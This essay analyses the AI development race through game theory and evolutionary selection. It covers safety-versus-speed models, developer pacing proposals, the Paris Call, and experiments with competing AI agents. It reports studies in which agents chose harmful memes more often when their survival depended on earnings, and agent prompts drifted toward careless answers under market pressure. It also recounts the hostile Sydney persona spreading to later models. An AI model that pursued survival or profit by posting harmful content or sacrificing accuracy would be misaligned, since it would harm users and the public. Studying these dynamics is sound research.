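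Developers also adopt each other's models when the weights are free to download. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's behavior. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and within weeks Tencent and Baidu had added it to their products, although both had models of their own. 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that had trained its own large models, stopped training the largest ones and began building business software on DeepSeek's. In March 2026 the American company behind the coding tool Cursor acknowledged that it had built its new model on one from Moonshot, another Chinese developer.

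The case of 01.AI involves both processes. Its own line of large models was eliminated, but this happened because managers compared it with a rival's and switched. Similarly, models are discontinued all the time, nearly always because someone decides to do it, as when a developer replaces an old model with a new one.

Some copying involves less judgment than this. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. A developer can train its own model on answers like these, a technique called distillation. The developer chooses to copy, but its model may pick up habits that nobody at either company has noticed, much as Chile picked up the parade marches. The developer's aims would explain why it trained on Claude's answers, but not why its model acquired those habits.

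So far, the leading developers have changed mainly by copying rivals, but that could shift. The industry is only a few years old in its present form, and the American census figures show much more elimination over ten years than over one. Investors have also been willing to cover heavy losses. If they stopped, developers could close quickly, and those with the least cash might go first, rather than those with the strictest or loosest models.

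### When copying the winner is a mistake

The importance of emulation seems to favor the incentive account, since people choose to copy. But incentive accounts usually assume that each actor picks its best reply, the action that earns it the most given what the others are doing. Copying the most successful rival can lead to a different outcome than choosing best replies would.

Suppose two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If a firm expects its rival to produce 30 units, its own best choice is also 30. Total output is then 60, the price is 40, and each firm makes a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 in total. Neither firm can earn more by changing its output while its rival's stays the same.

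Now one firm expands to 45 units, perhaps by mistake. The price falls to 25, so the firm earns 15 on each unit, or 675 in total. Its rival earns 15 on each of 30 units, or 450. The expansion was a blunder, because it reduced the firm's profit by 225, but it reduced the rival's by 450, so the firm that blundered is now the more profitable of the two.

A rival that calculated its most profitable output would cut its output to 22.5 and earn about 506. A rival that copied the higher earner would expand to 45. Total output would then be 90, the price would fall to 10, and both firms would earn nothing.

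Copying keeps both firms producing 45 and earning zero profit. If one firm cuts its output to 40, the price rises to 15 and its profit rises from zero to 200. The other firm, still producing 45, earns 225. A firm that judges its choices by comparison with its rival will conclude that cutting back was a mistake and return to 45.

Mark Schaffer argued in *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* (1989) that if the less profitable firm is the one that closes, a firm can improve its chances of survival by lowering its own profit, as long as it lowers its rival's profit more. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) that imitation has the same effect. When firms copy the most profitable firm and occasionally experiment at random, in the long run the industry spends nearly all its time at the output where price equals cost, which in this example is 45 for each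 firm.

The size of the effect depends on the number of firms. With two, calculating firms produce 60 units in total and copying firms produce 90. With five, the totals are 75 and 90, and with twenty they are about 86 and 90. In a crowded market, one firm's expansion barely affects any particular rival, so a firm can't get ahead by hurting the others. How firms make choices therefore matters most in an industry with few competitors, like the one that builds the most capable AI models.

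Customers benefit when firms copy each other, because the price falls from 40 to 10. But if each unit also harms outsiders, total harm would rise by half. An AI developer might rush out a model, lose money on it, and still take so many users from its closest rival that it looked like the winner. If the rival then rushed too, both could end up moving faster than either would have chosen by calculating its own profit. A restatement of the Darwinian argument that assumed each developer made its best reply to the others would therefore underestimate the danger.

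Incentives can still explain an output of 45 if each firm's managers want to maximize the gap between their own profit and the rival's, perhaps because investors support only the leader. Managers with that goal will choose 45 whatever the other firm does. Elimination, imitation and rivalry for first place all lead to the same output in this example, so we can't tell from the output alone which of them produced it. To predict the output from incentives, we have to know whether developers care about how much they earn or about who is ahead.

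How fiercely firms compete also depends on what they know. In *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (1999), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler had people play competing firms. Players competed less fiercely when they knew more about demand and costs, and more fiercely when they could see their rivals' output and profits. AI developers can easily see each other's launch dates and benchmark scores, but they know much less about how much shortening a safety test will eventually harm the company that does it.

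## How does an AI race as a coordination failure differ from natural selection?

An AI race is a coordination failure if developers hurry because they expect their rivals to hurry, although all of them would rather everyone slowed down. Natural selection could fill an industry with equally hasty developers even if none of them had any expectations about their rivals, provided the hasty ones grew faster or their habits spread more widely. The two processes can look the same from outside, but they differ in what developers need to know and in whether an agreement could stop the process.

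### Multipolar traps

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor does best by doing something that leaves them all worse off when they all do it. ("Multipolar" means that several parties hold power and none controls the rest.) The blogger Scott Alexander, who did much to popularize the idea, described in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) a competition for some goal X in which a competitor can get more of X by sacrificing something else that people value. The others then do the same, and eventually everyone loses what they sacrificed. In an AI race, X might be market share and the sacrificed value might be time for safety tests. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold such traps in check, and he expected technology to weaken all three.

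Writers on these traps often mix elimination with incentives. A page on the AI Alignment Forum uses the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications although the total grant money stays the same. It gives two reasons why they can't stop. One is elimination, since anyone who refused to compete would soon lose their place to someone who did, even if no scientist had ever noticed the problem. The other is an incentive. If all the scientists promised to limit their time, each would gain by breaking the promise, even if they all had jobs for life. This second reason is the one that fits the definition of a trap. Alexander's examples also mix the two. They include arms races, where governments watch their enemies, and the Malthusian trap, where a population grows until food runs short, whether or not anybody sees it coming.

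### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the AI race as a competition between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1 the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

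Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team's expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Its expected loss from the extra risk of disaster if it wins is *ε*/*n*. The two balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

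With *µ* = 1, the most that a team can gain from superior skill equals the most that it can gain from dropping its precautions. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

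Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, because they will risk less to beat a rival whose success they would accept. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When every team knows every team's capabilities, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so the race is most dangerous when it is close.

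Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

In this model, no team reproduces, copies a rival or goes out of business. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium by each cutting safety slightly in response to the others' cuts, which is an equilibrium process in Nozick's sense. Blind elimination doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If AI developers became more reckless after learning how close their rivals were, that would be evidence against blind elimination as the explanation, but not against copying.

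### Two games between developers

Two simple games show why the kind of race matters. In each, two developers choose whether to be careful or hurry, and the numbers are their payoffs.

| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both hurry | 1 each | 2 each |
| One hurries and the other is careful | 4 for the hurried one, 0 for the careful one | 3 for the hurried one, 0 for the careful one |

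In the first game, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other hurries. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the definition of a multipolar trap exactly. A mutual promise to be careful would not hold by itself, because each developer would gain 1 by breaking it. A fine of more than 1 for hurrying would make care the better choice in both cases.

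In the second game, a developer does best by being careful when all its rivals are careful. If a share *x* of its rivals are careful, it can expect 4*x* from being careful and 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*), or *x* + 2, from hurrying, so being careful is better when *x* is more than two thirds. Economists often reserve the term "coordination failure" for games like this, where everyone can get stuck at 2 even though they could all get 4, and nobody would want to switch once they did.

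Suppose all ten developers in the second game hurry. A developer that became careful alone would get a payoff of 0. But if eight agreed to be careful, each would have seven careful rivals out of nine, enough to make the agreement worth keeping, and the other two would gain by joining. In the first game, the same agreement would not last without a penalty for breaking it.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume people are completely selfish, when 95 percent selfish would be a better assumption. How much this helps depends on the game. In the first game, if a developer gives its rival's payoff 5 percent of the weight it gives its own, mutual care is worth 3.15 to it, while hurrying alone is still worth 4. Mutual care would be worth more only if that weight were above a third. In the second game, the share of careful rivals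 needed falls from 67 to about 62 percent, which would only matter in a race that was already close to the threshold.

### One equation for selection and for choice

The replicator equation describes how strategies spread through a population. Let *x* be the share of developers who are careful, *C* their average payoff, and *H* the average payoff of those who hurry. The share then changes over time *t* at the rate

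d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*C* − *H*)

Selection produces this equation if payoffs determine growth. Suppose the careful part of the industry grows at rate *C* and the hurried part at rate *H*. The ratio of careful to hurried business then grows at rate *C* − *H*, and converting that ratio to a share gives the equation.

Imitation can produce the same equation, though perhaps with a different speed of change. Suppose that no developer grows, shrinks or closes. From time to time, each compares its earnings with those of another developer picked at random. If the other earns more, it switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Comparisons between a careful developer and a hurried one happen in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), and the net switching toward care in these comparisons is proportional to *C* − *H*.

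In the first game, *C* − *H* is always −1. If 90 percent of developers start out careful, their share falls to half after 2.2 units of time and to a tenth after 4.4. In the second game, *C* − *H* is 3*x* − 2, so the careful share grows toward 100 percent if it starts at 70 percent but shrinks toward zero if it starts at 60. Neither the replicator equation nor the Price equation shows whether the careful developers went bankrupt or changed their minds, but the replicator equation does make predictions, because it assumes a particular link between payoffs and growth.

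The equation leaves out agreements. When no developer is careful, *x* is zero and stays at zero, since there is no careful developer to grow or to copy. A few careful newcomers wouldn't last in either game. Selection and payoff-based imitation would both leave all ten developers hurried, but eight of them could talk and agree to become careful together. To include that agreement, a modeler would have to change *x* by hand.

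### Imitation in an AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory to model an AI race. Developers need a certain number of rounds to reach supremacy in some field, earning a little in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed, *s*, but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains. A third group starts out safe, then copies its opponent's previous move.

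When the prize is near, it outweighs the smaller rewards, so we can ignore them. Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 rounds to win at normal speed, and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize and average 50 each per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and average 75(1 − *p*) each. An unsafe developer racing against a safe one averages 150(1 − *p*), and the safe one gets nothing.

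Everyone would therefore be better off if all developers were safe, provided *p* is more than a third. But Han and colleagues find that safe behavior spreads only if *p* is more than about 0.78, the point at which safe and unsafe developers do equally well when half of their opponents are safe. In general, the thresholds are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), and Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone.

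Both of the simple games occur inside this zone. At *p* = 0.6, each side gets 50 if both are safe and 30 if neither is. If only one is safe, it gets 0 and the unsafe side gets 60. Being unsafe is therefore always the better choice, as in the first game. At *p* = 0.7, the 30 falls to 22.5 and the 60 to 45, so each side does best by matching the other, as in the second game. A modest change in the risk can therefore turn a problem that needs enforcement into one that trust might solve.

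Outside the dilemma zone, regulation helps less in this model. If *p* is below a third, haste is better for everybody. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which builds on the same model, warns that punishing all unsafe behavior can suppress useful innovation when the race is short. When the race is long, safe strategies often win without regulation because developers care more about what they earn in each round.

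Han and colleagues write that social dynamics "selects" unsafe behavior, and a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), uses similar language. But the model describes social learning. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, occasionally make mistakes or try something different, and never go out of business. The population has 100 members, so the mathematics is closely related to the replicator equation, with some chance added. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a survey that summarizes the model, describes companies that skip some tests to go faster, which is an ordinary story about incentives. The imitators don't have to foresee anything, though, so the model doesn't quite describe a trap either.

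### Foresight and agreement

An AI race is a coordination failure only if the actors can foresee the payoffs, at least roughly, and could escape the race by agreement. Natural selection can happen without either condition, but only if some variants spread faster than others.

Coordination failure and natural selection can each occur without the other. Two developers with secure funding, no new competitors and no interest in copying each other could hurry for years in the first game without either strategy spreading at the other's expense.

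For the opposite case, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models lineages of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. Helpful systems give up resources to serve people, while self-directed systems use all of theirs to copy themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 of each, and that in every round the self-directed systems double while the helpful ones grow by half. After three rounds there are 800 self-directed systems and about 340 helpful ones. Then a shared failure strikes each lineage, and people mostly restore the systems that had helped them. If they restore 10 percent of the self-directed systems and 90 percent of the helpful ones, 80 self-directed systems and about 300 helpful ones remain. The helpful lineage is now larger, even though no system anticipated the failure or the rescue and none in either lineage could have made an agreement.

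A coordination failure is also bad by the standards of the people in it, whereas natural selection can lead to a result that everyone likes or that nobody has an opinion about. Calling the AI race a coordination failure therefore implies that the developers themselves would prefer a slower race, and their record gives some evidence about whether they would.

### What developers have said about their rivals

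Some developers' safety policies take their rivals' conduct into account. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy made a similar allowance, because Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already created a serious danger, the extra risk from its own systems would be small.

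These clauses set out in advance how a company will respond to its rivals' moves. The reasons the companies gave were about the expected consequences of their actions, as the trap account predicts. A conditional rule alone would not prove foresight, since selection can also produce conditional behavior.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorted his proposals by who would have to agree to them. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did. Common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress would require other companies in democratic countries to cooperate, and a global slowdown would require authoritarian governments to cooperate as well. He added that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government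 support.

Antitrust law is one legal obstacle to coordination, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They have some reason for suspicion, because an agreement to slow down for safety could look like a cartel's agreement to limit supply. But the dispute makes sense only if developers could change the outcome by agreeing, and natural selection alone gives no reason to expect that they could.

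Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to the September proposal. In a coordination failure, one would expect rivals to say they would like to slow down together while none of them stops alone. However, rivals can say this without meaning it. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei proposed to slow the race. A leader may favor a slowdown because it protects the lead.

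### Anthropic's delay

Amodei followed the proposal with a sacrifice by Anthropic. On November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces his reasons in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he was prepared to extend the delay if necessary.

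If hurrying were always the better choice, as in the first game, Anthropic should not have delayed alone. One possible explanation is that the delay set Anthropic back very little. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a news report that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, uses a forecasting model to estimate that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses each new leading model to help improve later ones. He thinks this could delay the main milestones by about two to four weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

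But a delay that makes little difference to the world can still hurt the company significantly. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security and similar projects. So it seems likely that the company's payoffs include safety itself, or that it hoped to influence its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how such influence might work. He says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and calls the strategy a "Race to the Top."

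Staff who leave for more careful employers can change the game. Suppose that in the first game a developer that hurries while its rival is careful loses staff worth 1.5, which cuts its payoff from 4 to 2.5. It then does better to be careful if its rival is careful. If both developers hurry, however, staff have no careful employer to join, and the payoffs stay at 1 each. Being careful is therefore the better choice only if more than two thirds of rivals are careful, as in the second game. If the careful developer also gained more than 1 from the people it hired, being careful would be the better choice whatever its rivals did.

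This mechanism combines deliberate choice with copying. Amodei intends the effect, but the other companies may adopt a practice without knowing how much recruits care about it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies that copy it. He also argues that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence makes its rivals race faster.

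His second objection bears on why Amodei doesn't stop. Amodei considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley defends a similar position with illustrative numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first, and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of being first, the overall chance of things going well is about 67 percent if it stays in the race and 60 percent if it stops. But if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry and lowers both chances by ten points, the overall chance if it stays falls to about 57 percent, and stopping is better. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strongly rivals respond to one another.

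Selection adds little to an explanation of why Anthropic waited, but it would apply to what happens next. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, caution will become rarer in the industry if the company loses customers and investors to faster rivals, and more common if it prospers and others copy it. As of early December 2026 it is too soon to know which will happen, and one delay by one company would be weak evidence either way.

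### The Paris Call

Three weeks before Amodei's announcement, several developers had signed a joint promise. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French president's office published on November 9, states that no single country, company or international organization can manage all the risks of AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, the Chinese developers and the governments of the United States and China are not on the list.

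The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to keep the ability to shut down their models, even during training. They did not promise to slow down, and the declaration sets no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration for lacking effective enforcement.

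That complaint would be decisive in the first game, where a promise without a penalty doesn't reduce the reward for hurrying. In the second, a promise can be enough if developers believe that most of their rivals will keep it, which is harder to believe when Google and Meta aren't signatories. Disclosure could help by showing which developers are careful. But the signatories also promised to disclose capabilities, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Their model doesn't let teams show one another their precautions and respond, so we can't use it to determine whether the declaration's disclosures would help on balance.

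The developers' record fits a coordination failure better than it fits blind selection, but it doesn't show which of the two games they are playing. In both games, every developer would rather they all be careful than all rush. The games differ in whether a developer would slow down if it were sure that all its rivals had, and no leading developer has yet been in that position.

Their statements may also give a skewed picture of what people in AI want. Amodei recalls asking himself early in his career whether he should work in the field at all. People who answered no do not run AI companies today and had no part in the Paris Call. Their absence is a kind of filtering, although it happened through deliberate choices and nobody failed. As a result, most of those who would have to agree to slow down had already decided that building AI was worth the risk.

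## Does selection language reveal outcomes that incentive language misses?

Selection language should be most useful where competition changes something that nobody was rewarding or trying to bring about. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming spread this way, and that competition could determine humanity's future this way too.

### A future that almost nobody would have chosen

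Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well. Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary, because a society can choose competition deliberately, as when it lets businesses compete for customers. A compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied doesn't count either, if the leading actors would have accepted it in advance.

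Assadi's main historical case is farming. It fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen this change if they could have decided together, but Stone Age technology did not allow them to.

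Farming can displace foraging even if nobody switches from one to the other. Suppose farmers begin as 1 percent of a population, and in each generation their numbers grow by 10 percent relative to the foragers. Without any switching, farmers make up half the population after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, and 99 percent after twice as long. Someone who knew exactly what every farmer and forager wanted, but not their birth and death rates, could not have predicted this.

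That case is close to the kind defenders of selection language need. It shows a gap in explanations based on choice, but not in economics as a whole, because economists have studied population growth since Thomas Malthus.

Assadi adds that competition may change what actors value. He imagines settlers spreading through space. In his scenario, those who use resources for anything except further settlement gradually lose out to those who don't. If the settlers' descendants later gained the power to choose their future, they would choose it with values that competition had altered. Incentive accounts tend to miss this because they usually take what people want as given.

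He names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that people dislike but that give their adopters an advantage. Strong coordination could achieve the same without a world government, as when countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Or defense might become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

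If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Invented probabilities of 80, 70 and 80 percent give a lower bound of about 45 percent. This bound assumes inevitability, which is a strong assumption. If uncontrolled competition had an even chance of leading somewhere that many people would have chosen anyway, the bound would fall to about 22 percent.

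Assadi's definition also describes an outcome without specifying the mechanism. He lists large externalities among the possible routes to an evolutionary future, and he treats preventing such a future as a collective action problem, a standard idea in economics. So an evolutionary future could come about entirely through incentives, without any variant reproducing or dying out.

He concedes that the modern world seems to show more choice and imitation than selection, but this might not last. People today are rich enough to afford practices that put them at a disadvantage, and population growth could eventually use up that surplus. Technology also now changes too fast for the best-adapted institutions to take over before conditions change again, but selection would have more time to work if technological progress slowed. For now, this rapid change counts against selection as an explanation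 of the AI industry, where conditions change faster than almost anywhere else.

### When institutions stop needing people

The farming case is about conquest and population. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future without conquest and without any AI system seeking power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labor, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Someone can buy coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she has money mainly because she works too.

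States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given even autocratic governments a reason to educate their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to the public. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. Using that money to support people who had lost their jobs would help them, but would also make them more dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

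Most of this argument is about incentives. Companies automate to keep up with rivals, and governments adopt AI to keep up with other governments. Kulveit and colleagues write that the effect could come from "individuals and institutions following their local incentives." They also predict that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose their place to those who don't, which is a claim about selection.

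The evolutionary part of the argument is more useful for explaining why institutions served people in the first place. Suppose states that educated their people became richer and better at war. Competition between states would then have favored education even if no ruler cared about citizens' welfare. Welfare would have spread because it was connected with power, and AI could break that connection. One can make the same point in terms of incentives, but a list of what rulers want today would not show how far welfare depends on that connection.

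Kulveit and colleagues rely on selection most heavily when they discuss culture. They argue that when an idea badly harmed the community that held it, the idea tended to disappear along with the community. This limit would weaken if AI systems could keep an idea in circulation without human believers. Their early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

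No developer wanted Sydney to spread, and AI companies now usually adjust their models to prevent it. The users who posted conversations with Sydney probably found them funny or alarming. Their motives explain why they posted, but explaining why this personality lasted while thousands of dull ones vanished also requires tracing how the conversations were copied.

The forecast is more open to doubt than these mechanisms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Institutions would still need people if progress stopped before machines could replace most human labor.

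### A market whose agents knew nothing about it

Unlike history, an experiment can show what competition does when nobody is pursuing an advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market in which AI agents did not know how the market worked.

Each population had 20 agents, all running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave.

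Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and the length of the answer didn't matter. In the other, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and the same model wrote a variation of that survivor's prompt.

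Nobody told the agents how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
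| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

When errors were heavily penalized, prompts came to include advice to work step by step and double-check. Heavy penalties on token use instead led to lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory."

At first, the average agent lost about 215 units a round in the market with fines and 209 in the market with token charges. By the last round, the average agent in the market with fines was earning about 70 units a round. In the other market, token charges had ruined the answers, but the average agent was still losing 60 units a round.

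The neutral condition had no selection. There were no payments or bankruptcies, and in each round rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two others, also chosen at random. Accuracy and length both rose, though with only ten runs neither change was statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that rewriting tends to make prompts more elaborate, which in the Price equation would be a change within lineages.

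This possible bias makes the fall in accuracy more impressive, since selection may have had to overcome it, but selection may not account for all of the rise to 94 percent. Compared with the neutral condition, final accuracy was 27 points higher in the market with fines and 57 points lower in the market with token charges. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the drop in token use. Token use in the market with fines was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition, so the longer answers there may have come from rewriting alone.

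Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that AI evolution can happen, and they made it deliberately unrealistic. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted the number of agents, the number of rounds and the rewriting instructions after a pilot. The agents didn't trade, talk or set prices, no market charged for both errors and tokens, and customers never stopped paying for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that bad agents would find it harder to succeed where customers check the work, but point out that in some fields customers can't or don't check.

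### Could an economist have predicted the fall in accuracy?

The agents' own incentives can't explain the change, because the agents knew nothing about the market and so expected nothing from it. Like Alchian's travelers, they succeeded or failed without foresight.

But an analyst who had read the payment rule could have predicted the result. A wrong answer earned as much as a right one, so a careful answer of 443 tokens lost 343 units, while a careless one of 90 tokens made a profit of 10. The analyst would also have needed to know that language models get more arithmetic right when they write out their reasoning, but Pilgrim and colleagues already knew this and chose the task because of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show an outcome that only evolutionary thinking could have predicted.

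Biologists would call accuracy and length correlated traits, meaning that selection on one also changes the other. Their correlation across all 1,751 agents was 0.82 and was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model, not the market. If only length affects success and accuracy rises in a straight line with length, the change in average accuracy is the change in average length times the slope of the line.

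Suppose half of the agents write 400 tokens and get 60 percent of their answers right, while the other half write 200 tokens and get 20 percent right. The slope of accuracy on length is 0.2 percentage points per token. If a market that puts no price on accuracy raises the brief agents' share to three quarters of the population, average length falls from 300 to 250 tokens and accuracy falls by 10 points, from 40 to 30 percent.

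Economists reach a similar result with a different argument. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some tasks better than others. Suppose a worker is willing to work 40 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them between speed and quality. If her employer can measure only speed and pays even a small bonus for it, she earns the most by spending all 40 hours on speed. The employer may therefore prefer a fixed wage, even though speed is easy to measure and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

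Using the same theory, an economist would expect inaccurate answers from agents that pay for tokens but not for errors, and would suggest charging for both. In the final rounds, the careful population averaged 443 tokens per answer and a 6 percent error rate, while the brief population averaged 160 tokens and a 90 percent error rate. If tokens cost one unit each, careful answers cost less overall once the fine for an error exceeds about 337 units. The fine of 500 from the other market would have been enough, but the payment per answer would have had to rise to about 473 for careful agents to break even.

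### What the payment rule does not show

Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker knows about the bonus, so she can change her behavior as soon as the employer announces it. In Pilgrim's population, behavior could change only as useful prompts appeared and spread. The two theories can therefore predict the same final state for a market but different paths to it.

Agents that know the rules can change at once. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents based on ten models chose internet memes to post on a simulated social network. Some memes were harmful, such as an edited photograph that called for hanging a politician. When the researchers made an agent's survival in the market depend on its financial results, it chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average. The agents adopted this strategy from the first round and showed no clear trend afterward, as one would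 expect if they were responding to a threat they understood.

The same study shows that incentives and selection can work in opposite directions. The agents seemed to expect harmful memes to benefit them, yet in tournaments the more ethical agents finished higher overall. Someone who knew only what the agents wanted and believed would predict more harmful posts. But if successful agents had multiplied and unsuccessful ones had disappeared, ethical agents might have become more common. Economists can allow for mistaken beliefs, but they need something like selection to explain how the population might correct those beliefs.

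Pilgrim's records of descent show another effect that the payment rule would not have revealed. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. On average, the leading lineage made up 93 percent of the final population, compared with 32 percent in the neutral condition.

Any peculiarity in that founder's prompt could have spread with it, even if it had no effect on length. Suppose one of the 20 founding prompts made an agent careless with customers' private data. If this fault made no difference to profits, its lineage would have about a one in twenty chance of taking over. The fault could then become universal even though nobody wanted it and the market never rewarded it. Biologists call this hitchhiking. A selection account could not predict which fault would spread, but it does give a reason to track how many lineages remain.

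### Competition for approval

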